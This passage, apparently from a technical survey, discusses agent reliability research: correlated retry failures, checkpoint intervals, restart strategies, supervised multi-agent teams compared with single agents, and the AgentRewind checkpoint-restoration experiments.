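All of this assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, and agents' attempts plainly are not. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and 68% of the runs succeeded. If every task had been equally hard, the agent would have succeeded in all eight runs on about seven tasks, and there would almost certainly have been no task on which it failed all eight. Instead, it succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28.

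Retrying helps less when some problems are much harder for a model than others. In Iyengar's figures, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give a 96% chance of at least one correct answer. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model may not help much, since Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems.

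To see the effect on the schools inference, we can assume that the 0.6 success rate on a sound table is an average. In a quarter of cases the modelling worker has a blind spot and never succeeds, and in the rest it succeeds 80% of the time.

| Failed attempts | Faulty table, if attempts are independent | Faulty table, if the worker may have a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
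| 3 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Many | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0.50 |

After three failures, the supervisor can be nearly certain that another identical retry is pointless, but it can't tell whether the table or the worker caused the failures. It would do better to inspect the table or give the stage to a different kind of worker than to keep counting failures.

Verifiers repeat their mistakes too. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Taking a majority of nine calls to these judges raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so $a/b$ fell slightly. Majority voting over nine calls did help on a set of hard science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

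A failed attempt may also make the next one worse. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent that keeps its failed attempt in context, so that it succeeds with probability $p_0$ at first and a lower probability $p_1$ afterwards. Its chance of success within $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

Yang applies this to a coding product whose vendor reported solving 76.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, 98.6% would be solved within three. The model matches the reported figure if $p_1$ is 0.113, but this doesn't test the model, because one adjustable number was fitted to one result. The same pattern could arise without contamination if some tasks are hard for the agent. Yang also cites an agent that solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five, where independence would predict 87%, even though every attempt started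 fresh. Clearing the context would help with contamination but not with a task the agent cannot do.

### How often to save

Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out in 1974 how often a computer job should save its state. Let each save take time $C$, let failures come at random with an average of $M$ between them, and suppose that $C$ is much smaller than $M$. Saving every $T$ hours costs $C/T$ of each hour. A failure loses half an interval on average, which costs another $T/2M$. The sum is smallest when

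$$T = \sqrt{2CM}.$$

Young's example was a computer that took 15 seconds to save and failed every 14.72 hours, which gives an interval of about 21 minutes between saves. If saving the 90-minute calculation in the schools project took 30 seconds and the computer crashed every 20 hours, the interval would be about 35 minutes, so the program should save twice during the calculation.

Operators of large training clusters still use the formula, and departing from it moderately adds little overhead. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that failed every 56.2 hours, where each save took up to about half a minute. In one phase of training the operators saved every 81.5 minutes, although the formula gives an hour or less. The total overhead was 1.82%, against a theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

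*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) adapts the calculation to an agent whose errors are discovered only when a verifier checks a segment of work. After a failed check, the agent must redo the whole segment instead of half of it on average, so the factor of two in Young's formula disappears. If a check takes as long as two steps and an error occurs every 50 steps, the agent should check and save every 10 steps, whereas Young's formula would give 14.

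### Faults that surface late

Young assumed that someone notices a failure at about the time it happens. This is reasonable for a crash, but the watt-hour error stays hidden for the three hours of modelling and reporting. If the harness saves every 35 minutes and keeps the last three checkpoints, all three contain the bad table by the time the error shows up in the draft.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied such hidden faults in large computers. Young's interval still applies if the system keeps every checkpoint and can tell when the fault began, because the detection delay then adds the same loss to each fault however often the system saves. With limited storage, the system may no longer have a good checkpoint. They considered a ten-day job on a machine that had a fault every 8.76 hours, took about 17 minutes on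 average to detect it, and kept three checkpoints. With saves that took ten minutes, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and the risk of losing every good checkpoint was 1 in 2,617. With saves that took one minute, the best interval fell to under 35 minutes and the risk rose to one in two, because three closely spaced checkpoints cover a shorter period.

One remedy is to save less often. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) finds that when detection takes longer than Young's interval, the best interval is slightly longer than the detection time. Aupy and colleagues prefer to verify the work just before a save, so that a good checkpoint always exists. That guarantee holds only if the verifier never accepts corrupt data. An agent's verifier usually accepts some ($b > 0$), so it is safer to keep the artifacts of every finished stage as well.

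### When restarting pays

A restart can save time even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Suppose an operation takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 200 minutes otherwise, with no way to tell in advance which it will be. Without restarts, it takes 29 minutes on average. If the harness restarts it each time it runs past 10 minutes, the average falls to about 11.

Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021), in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, explain why. A look at the process at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long run than in a short one. If completion times have mean $\langle T\rangle$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average time remaining at that moment is

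$$\frac{\langle T\rangle}{2}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\langle T\rangle^2}\right).$$

Occasional random restarts therefore save time if the standard deviation exceeds the mean. In the example, the average time remaining is about 70 minutes and a fresh run takes 29, so these restarts save time unless each one needs more than about 41 minutes of setup. Restarting an operation that always takes 30 minutes saves no time.

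Choosing when to restart normally requires knowing how completion times vary. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman described a schedule that works without this knowledge. It limits successive attempts to 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 units of time and so on, repeating short attempts and gradually adding longer ones. If the best possible schedule takes an average time of $\ell$, theirs takes at most a constant factor times $\ell \log \ell$, and no other schedule that works for every distribution can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

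The proof requires independent attempts, a reliable way to recognise success, and unlimited time. Agents usually lack all three. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, point out that if a task needs more model calls than the longest attempt in a schedule allows, the schedule never succeeds, while one uninterrupted attempt might. Under a fixed budget, the supervisor should restart only when a fresh attempt with the remaining budget is more likely to succeed than the current one. This favours a restart when the current attempt becomes less likely to finish with each further step, but restarting a slow attempt that is close to finishing discards its work.

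Even when a warning of failure is accurate, whether restarting helps depends on how often fresh attempts succeed. If half of 100 attempts would succeed when left alone, and an alarm is right 90% of the time in both groups, it stops 45 attempts that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If fresh attempts succeed 80% of the time, the 50 restarts produce 40 successes in place of 5, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 85%. If fresh attempts never succeed, the same alarm lowers it to 45%. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), which gave coding agents a shared token budget, uninterrupted work beat restarts triggered by a learned predictor in all four settings.

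## Supervised teams compared with single agents

Every check and instruction from a supervisor uses tokens that a single agent could spend on the task. Researchers test whether a team is worth this overhead by comparing it with one agent that has the same tools and, ideally, the same budget. These comparisons test division of labour and central checking, but do not isolate the effect of backtracking.

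### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Researchers at Google and MIT ran a large comparison of this kind. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations in the latest version of their study. Each configuration combines a benchmark, a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and one of five arrangements:

- A single agent does everything.
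- Three independent agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three workers over as many as five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also message each other.

All five had the same tools and task prompts, and the researchers set out to match their total budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The centralised team is the plainest case of a supervisor with workers. Its success rates, averaged over the models, were as follows:

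| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
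| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

The +80.8% on Finance Agent is the best result for any team in the study. The worst is −70.0%, for independent agents on PlanCraft, where all four kinds of team did at least 39% worse than the single agent. With each benchmark weighted equally, the single agent averages 45.5% and the centralised team 43.9%. Without Finance Agent, the averages are 47.6% and 40.1%, so most of the study's evidence for using a supervisor comes from one benchmark.

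Records of individual runs suggest why the two extremes differ. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so the first two assignments only added messages. On Finance Agent, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of capacity to explore either in depth. The team could assign news, filings and business operations to separate workers because none needed another's results to begin.

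It is unclear how closely the budgets matched. The published settings allow a single agent 10 iterations, but allow each of the three workers in a centralised team three iterations per round, or 45 in all for the team. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, and single agents took 7.2. If the teams did have a larger allowance, their losses are stronger evidence against them, and their gain on Finance Agent is weaker evidence for them.

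### What "17.2 times" measures

The study is often quoted for finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a centralised team only 4.4 times. These figures do not compare numbers of wrong answers, because the single agent failed on more than half of the tasks and no team could fail 17 times as often.

Kim and colleagues use two measures with similar names. The task-level measure is the ratio of failure rates:

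$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}},$$

where $P$ is the share of tasks completed. They report average success rates of 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for independent agents and 46.3% for centralised teams. By this measure, independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams failed about equally often.

The error amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from an analysis of the tokens in each run's record, and estimate how much extra work results from failures of coordination. Decentralised teams score 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. The ranking supports the idea of checking workers' outputs before combining them. But Kim and colleagues assigned each arrangement a single value for all six benchmarks, and once they accounted for their other measures, error amplification had no clear effect of its own on success (p = 0.66).

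The centralised team reduced some types of error more than others. Single agents omitted an earlier fact they needed at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for the centralised team. Contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. Numerical errors, which include mistakes in converting units, fell only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. The watt-hour mistake in the schools example is a numerical error, the type that central checking reduced least.

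On BrowseComp-Plus, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers by 2 to 5 percentage points in all three model families. Differences this small on 100 tasks could be due to chance, but they don't support the common practice of reserving the best model for the supervisor. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, traced most failures to the orchestrator.

### The 45% threshold

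Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops paying once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression, an equation with 20 parameters fitted to all 260 results. In the part that concerns team size, the predicted benefit of more agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P_{\text{single}},$$

where $P_{\text{single}}$ is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at 0.170, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

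The threshold estimate is uncertain. The 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be below the average success rate or well above it. The 0.236 is statistically significant if all 260 results are independent (p = 0.004), but results from the same benchmark resemble each other, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.105. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding and cite a result that remains significant after the correction (p = 0.004). But that result is for a different term, which shows only that tasks that are easy for a single agent also tend to be easy for a team.

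The individual results give the idea partial support. On SWE-bench Verified, the centralised team helped all three models that scored below 45% alone and hurt all six that scored above it. On Terminal-Bench, the team helped two of the six models that scored below 45% alone, hurt two and made no difference to the other two. A low single-agent score may leave room for improvement, but adding a supervisor doesn't always lead to it.

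Each of these scores comes from only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Chance alone would produce some of the pattern, because a model with an unlucky low score will usually do better on the next run. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found that the team beat the single agent in five of the same 18 comparisons and scored 4.2 points lower on average.

The full regression has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation among results held out from the fitting. A version with only the LLM's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination, such as message density and error amplification, add almost nothing to the predictions.

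The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It chose the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, while a rule based on capability alone managed 54%. But these configurations came from the same benchmarks and models as the rest. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation chose the hybrid team for each, and it was never the best. The equation also ranked the single agent above the centralised team, and was wrong about that too:

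| Model | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

So a supervisor can help a newer model search, even though the older models gained nothing from one on average. A small trial on the actual task would guide a developer better than the 45% rule.

### Anthropic's Research system

The best-known report in favour of supervised teams is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. It describes the Research feature of the Claude app, in which a lead agent plans a search and gives parts of it to subagents. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings, and the lead agent then decides whether to search further or write the answer.

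A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal evaluation. That gain is relative, so it could be a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. A language model graded the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Outsiders can't check the tasks or the scores. Willison, who had doubted that using several agents was worth the added complexity, wrote that Anthropic's post had persuaded him.

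In one of Anthropic's examples, the task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The supervised team split the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed. This task is unusually easy to divide because each board can be looked up independently of the others.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Much of a team's advantage on such tasks may therefore come from the extra reading and thinking that using several agents allows.

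### Comparisons at equal budget

To separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of spending more, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits a team's lead over one run of a single agent into two parts:

$$p_{\text{team}} - p_{\text{one}} = \underbrace{\bigl[p_{\text{team}} - f(B)\bigr]}_{\text{coordination}} + \underbrace{\bigl[f(B) - p_{\text{one}}\bigr]}_{\text{extra computing}}.$$

Here $f(B)$ is the best accuracy achievable with the team's budget $B$ when agents don't communicate, for instance by sampling several answers and taking a vote. Anthropic's 90.2% measures the left-hand side. Argus used 1.41 times the tokens of a single agent, so its lead also mixes the two parts.

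In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, one of nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a single run answered 67.0% of the questions correctly. Five agents that debated for two rounds answered 71.5% correctly, but a simple vote over their first answers was right 74.7% of the time. The extra computing therefore added nearly 8 points, and the discussion then removed about 3.

Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than baselines that used repeated sampling or had a matched budget, and they scored no higher in 74% of the comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average describes only the selected studies. Many of the comparisons also tested debate among equals on short questions rather than a supervisor directing a long project.

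Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts. Each had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design, debate, averaged 38.0%. The teams outperformed the single agent with only 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning under either approach. At larger budgets, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

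They also offer a theoretical reason. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context and $M$ the messages that agents would pass on after reading $C$. Processing information cannot add to what it reveals about the answer, so

$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. A summary of the meter files can't contain more about the schools than the files do. The inequality assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context. If it overlooks something in the middle of a long document, a worker that read only that part may report it, and then the team can do better. The argument also leaves out new information, such as a web page that only one worker opened.

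Whether a team helps also depends on who designed it. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that design their own teams. Taking a vote over five answers from one model usually did better than these systems and often cost less than a tenth as much. In more than 90% of cases, the GPT-5 agents in one of the six systems agreed immediately, so their discussion changed nothing.

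The same researchers then designed a task suited to a team. Each problem contains a month of share prices for many companies and several investors' trades, and the goal is to find which investor could have reached a target profit first. In the team they designed by hand, one agent identifies the parts of the problem, others extract each investor's data, and others calculate. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with the five-answer vote and 96.5% with this team, at a similar cost. Ordinary code directed the agents and made the final comparison between investors, so it may account for some of the gain. With the self-designed teams, GPT-5 gained at most 6 points on the same task, which suggests that a supervisor that has to work out how to divide the task may miss most of the benefit.

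Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost*, compared a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent, allowing both the same number of model calls for improving their prompts. The team completed 76.9% of a set of simulated household tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team also used 1.8 times as many calls in the test. All the roles used the same small model, with 7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to current systems.

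### How both results can be right

Anthropic let the computing budget grow, whereas the equal-budget studies held it fixed. If the extra computing helps enough, a team can nearly double a single agent's score even when the coordination term in the equation is zero or negative. The total gain and its price matter to someone choosing between two products, but a researcher who wants to know whether supervision itself works needs the coordination term.

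A single agent can't always use a larger budget, because its context fills up. *OrchBench* (2026) simulates this by varying the context size. At 16,000 tokens, teams scored 0.302 higher than a single agent on the benchmark's quality measure. At 128,000 tokens, their advantage was only 0.007, and they did worse than a single agent in 82% of the comparisons. Even at that size, teams led by 0.362 on problems with 100 subtasks, where a single agent had to compress its context 240 times on average. Many current models accept around a million tokens, so a task now has to be much longer before context limits alone justify a team.

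The tasks also differ in how they divide. Finding a list of board members splits into separate searches, and the answers only have to be combined at the end. In PlanCraft, each step changes which steps are possible next. BrowseComp-Plus is in between, because agents can search different places at once, but an answer may depend on a chain of clues. This could explain why the supervisor brought a large gain in Anthropic's evaluation and almost none for the older models in Kim and colleagues' browsing test, although the budgets and models also differed.

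### Dividing work by context

Anthropic has since become more cautious about teams. Its *Building multi-agent systems*, published in January 2026, advises developers to start with a single agent. It reports that some companies spent months building elaborate teams, then found that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. In Anthropic's tests, teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

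The post gives three situations in which using several agents consistently helps. The first is when a subtask would fill the context with material that later work doesn't need, such as a long order history during a technical support call. The second is when independent searches can run in parallel, although Anthropic says the main benefit is thoroughness and the whole job often takes longer. The third is specialisation, for example when one agent would otherwise choose among more than about 20 tools.

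The advice most relevant to supervisors is to divide work by what each agent needs to know, not by type of activity. In a common design, separate agents plan, write, test and review a software feature. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a team like this used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Each handoff lost some of the reasons behind earlier decisions, so Anthropic recommends having the agent that builds a feature also write its tests.

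This is a reason against dividing the schools analysis into four stages. Cleaning and modelling share a lot of context, and an agent that had cleaned the table itself would be more likely to suspect an error in the units when a school's consumption looked absurd. Collecting the files is easier to divide because each school's records are separate.

Dividing the cleaning by school would save time but could hide the error. Suppose four workers clean ten files each, and one receives all the watt-hour files. Its figures would be consistent with each other, and it would have no other schools' files to compare them with. A single agent with all forty files could detect that the figures in ten of them are about a thousand times too high. When the work is divided, only the supervisor can make that comparison, and only if the workers report their totals.

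Using a separate verifier is the only way of dividing work by activity that Anthropic widely recommends, because checking a finished product requires little knowledge of how it was made. The verifier receives the artifact, the criteria and the tools for testing it. Verifiers most often fail by approving work after only one or two tests pass. To prevent this, Anthropic recommends requiring specific checks, such as running the full test suite and trying some inputs that should fail. It adds that stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge a subagent's work without a separate verifier.

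### Day-long projects with newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and tasks much shorter than a supervised research project. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, came closer to current practice. They gave agents 24 hours and one GPU to enter machine learning competitions, where a good enough score earns a medal. The main model was GLM 5.2, which can run code and edit files.

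The study compared one long session with three kinds of team on 14 competitions. An agent can make several submissions but must choose one as its final entry without seeing the official scores. The last column shows how often the agents would have won a medal if they had always chosen their best submission.

| Arrangement | Medals with the chosen submission | Medals with the best submission |
|---|---|---|
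| One session | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One session, encouraged to delegate to subagents | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three separate sessions | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three sessions that can message each other | 33.3% | 53.0% |

No team did better than the single session. The loss from delegating could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, but the loss in the last row is too large for chance to explain. All three sessions shared one machine and may have slowed each other down.

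The last row also shows how much poor judgement can hurt results. The sessions that exchanged messages had a medal-winning submission in 53.0% of cases but finished with one in only 33.3%, because the agents' own validation scores were higher for other versions. Allowing them to return to earlier work would not have helped without a better way to recognise which version was best.

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran the published versions of four elaborate machine learning systems with the same models, hardware and time as the single session. The single session matched or beat all four with every leading model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the four systems had a higher average than the single session, so weaker models may still benefit from a predefined procedure.

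Another of their experiments comes closer to backtracking, though it involves no team. A program ran a series of shorter sessions within the 24 hours and used one of four rules to choose where each session started. One rule always continued from the latest solution, and another returned to the solution with the best validation score. A third balanced good scores against solutions it had rarely tried, and the last started afresh every time. No rule had a statistically significant advantage. The largest gap, between the balancing rule and starting afresh, was 2.7 points on a 100-point scale of rank against human competitors, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

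According to the researchers, it mattered little which solution the program handed the agent, because an agent with notes on earlier solutions can decide for itself what to reuse. The first three rules selected among complete solutions. Argus's Manager reopens one stage of a longer project and keeps the rest, which none of the four rules did.

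## Experiments on continuing, restarting and restoring

After a failed check, an agent can continue repairing its work, restart from scratch, or restore a point saved partway through. The AgentRewind experiments of August 2026 compare the three most directly. Zhuang and colleagues gave the same models the same tasks and varied what happened after a failure. The agent worked alone and decided for itself when to go back, with no supervisor and no finished stage to reopen.

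### How AgentRewind goes back

Each time the model is about to act, the harness saves a checkpoint

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ is the state of its files at the same moment. The agent has two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what the agent wrote, ran and changed after each. The other returns the agent to a checkpoint of its choice, and requires a note to carry back. A useful note might name an assumption that turned out to be false and suggest something else to try.

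Once the agent has chosen a checkpoint, the harness does the following:

1. It reverses later edits to the files, brings back deleted files and removes new ones.
2. It rebuilds the context from the log, without calling the model or running any earlier command again.
3. It adds the new note to the context, together with the notes from any earlier returns.
4. It asks the model for its next action.

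The harness restores only the workspace directory, and even that incompletely. If the workspace is a Git repository, for example, the harness restores the files but not the repository's history.

### Results on 82 engineering tasks

The team built a benchmark, MettleBench, from the materials of five existing ones. Each of its 82 tasks is an engineering assignment with 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, the program describes only the first requirement that fails. A run ends when every requirement passes, or when five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement. There is no limit on time or tokens.

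Under the restart strategy, each new attempt began with the original files, an empty context and a record of the checking program's reports on earlier attempts. The team also tried a safety monitor, a small model that reviewed every action before it ran and could block it. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a safety monitor | 34.1% | 36.2% |
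| Restart, with a record of failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Restore, with the agent's notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Restoring beat continuing by a statistically significant margin with both models. Its lead over restarting was significant with GPT-5.4, but with GPT-5.4 mini it could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The advantage was modest on tasks with few steps and much larger on longer ones. Restoring also beat continuing by 16 to 26 percentage points in three different harnesses, so the gain doesn't depend on one program's design. The monitor was a poor substitute, since it nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate.

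On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, restoring completed 74 tasks (83.1%), continuing 70 (78.7%) and restarting 63 (70.8%). Restoring still came first, but its lead of four tasks over continuing is weak evidence that it works better. Restarting had been well ahead of continuing in the earlier results but was well behind it here.

A likely reason is that MettleBench contains many operations that destroy something the agent needs later, such as rewriting a repository's history or regenerating a file over its own source. Restarting brings back whatever the agent destroyed. When the existing work is mostly sound, restarting only discards it. The team did not test this explanation.

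The way MettleBench selects tasks probably favours restoring. It includes a task only if doing the work in the wrong order makes a later requirement fail, so an agent that gets the order wrong has a lot to gain from restoring. Restoring is never strictly necessary, though, because MettleBench also confirmed that a script that never goes back can complete every task.

The restarting and restoring agents also worked from different kinds of notes. The harness compiled the restart record from the checking program's output, whereas the restoring agent wrote its own notes about what it had tried. Some of restoring's lead may therefore come from better notes rather than a better starting point. Testing restarts with notes written by the agent would separate the two effects.

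All the agents also had a reliable outside check, and the team acknowledge that AgentRewind depends on one to recognise that work has stalled. In the schools example, such a check would be a program that alerts the agent to implausible consumption figures. The results show how well an agent recovers after a problem has been detected, but the cleaning worker that misread the watt-hour files never detected its mistake.

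### A repair that could not recreate the original

In one task, the agent, GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair how the astronomy software library Astropy handles FITS, a file format for telescope images. It then had to catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed. Those six had to stay unchanged because the repaired library was supposed to reject them.

The continue-only agent repaired the library correctly, but then ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six malformed files with valid images. The agent noticed and made new malformed files. The library correctly rejected them, but their contents did not match the originals. The agent finished with nine of the ten requirements met and could not meet the last.

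Each restart brought back the original files but discarded the library repair. The agent restarted 26 times and kept failing, sometimes because it damaged the files again and sometimes because it left out part of the paperwork. Its last attempt met eight requirements.

The agent with AgentRewind also chose the wrong mode. It then returned to the checkpoint just before it ran the catalogue program. This restored the six files and kept the repaired library. Its note recorded what the wrong mode had done. It ran the program again in the right mode and met all ten requirements.

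The checkpoint was useful here because it came after the good work and before the damage. It was fairly easy to find because a single command caused the damage, which showed up soon afterwards.

### Fifty runs that had already failed

A strategy can perform well by avoiding failures or by recovering from them. To measure recovery alone, the team took 50 runs in which GPT-5.4 had continued until it failed five times in a row. They copied the context and files from the end of each run and started two new runs from there. Both received the same account of the failure and a request to try something different, but only one could go back to an earlier point.

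Continuing rescued 4 of the 50 runs (8%) and restoring rescued 15 (30%). The average share of requirements met rose by 5.1 percentage points with continuing and 12.2 with restoring.

This is the best controlled of the AgentRewind experiments, because both runs in a pair began in the same state. The team selected cases in which continuing had already failed, so the 8% is weak evidence of how often an ordinary repair succeeds. Restoring also failed in 35 of the runs, even though the agent knew which requirement it had missed. The experiment had no restart arm, so it is unclear whether some of the 15 would also have succeeded from an empty context.

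### Restoring only part of the state

The team also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, again with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Restores files and context, carries notes back | 87.8% |
| Leaves the context as it was | 65.9% |
| Carries no notes back | 51.2% |
| Leaves the files as they were | 43.9% |
| Never goes back (the continue strategy) | 62.2% |

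Two of the partial versions did worse than never going back. The version that left the files alone scored 18 points lower than continuing, probably because the agent's context no longer matched its workspace. If the schools agent returns to the moment before cleaning but the faulty table stays on disk, its context contains no record of the cleaning. The agent no longer remembers the commands that produced the table, so it may mistake the table for part of the original material. An agent that had continued would know where the table came from.

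Going back without notes causes a different problem. The agent returns to the point where it went wrong with no sign that it has been there before. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because the team set the model's temperature, which controls how much its choices vary, to zero. An agent that read the same context again was therefore likely to make the same choice. With more variation, it would sometimes take another path by luck. Even so, writing notes takes little time compared with repeating hours of work.

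Leaving the context alone did the least harm. The agent still knew what it had tried, and this version completed slightly more tasks than continuing did. But it fell 22 points short of the full system, so the full record of the failed attempt seems to have done more harm than a short note about it. This suggests that a supervisor should give a worker reopening a stage a fresh context with a note about the failure, rather than the previous worker's whole transcript.

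### Why errors in the context matter

A model predicts text that fits what came before, so a record full of errors may make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model received a list of words, each with a number attached. On each turn it was given one of the words and added that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record in which a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at the 100th turn. An answer counted as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

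The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Some models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history but still got worse when the history contained mistakes. Increasing a model's size therefore helped with long contexts but did not remove this weakness.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Current agents that reason before each step may therefore be less affected than the older results suggest. The AgentRewind experiment can't confirm this or rule it out, because a failed attempt left in the context can mislead an agent in other ways, such as by describing files that no longer exist.

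Adding up numbers is also far simpler than most agents' work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled the effect. In one such failure, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough estimates, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do.

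Asking models to check their own work did not reliably help. The researchers told models to verify the previous total at every turn before adding to it. Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of context sooner because the checks took up so much space. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Dahal and colleagues found a similar weakness in a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose workers rated their own proofs with accuracy little better than chance.

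Removing the old answers worked better. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. This method suits a running total because the latest figure contains everything the model needs, but a cleaning worker that could no longer see which files it had already converted might convert some of them twice.

When a model retries in the same context with no new evidence, its earlier errors may therefore encourage more, and it may not be able to tell that they are errors. Outside feedback helps only with the second problem, and the agents that continued in the 50 paired runs had plenty of feedback.

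### Early commitments

The best step to return to is often earlier than it seems. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by moving from fact to fact in a database, where there was always a valid path to the answer. They compared the usual agent, which picks whichever next step looks best, with beam search, which keeps several promising paths open, and with their own method, FLARE. FLARE simulates several steps ahead, uses the results to score the next step, takes only that step, and then plans again.

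They also set traps, which were first steps that looked good but led away from the answer.

| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
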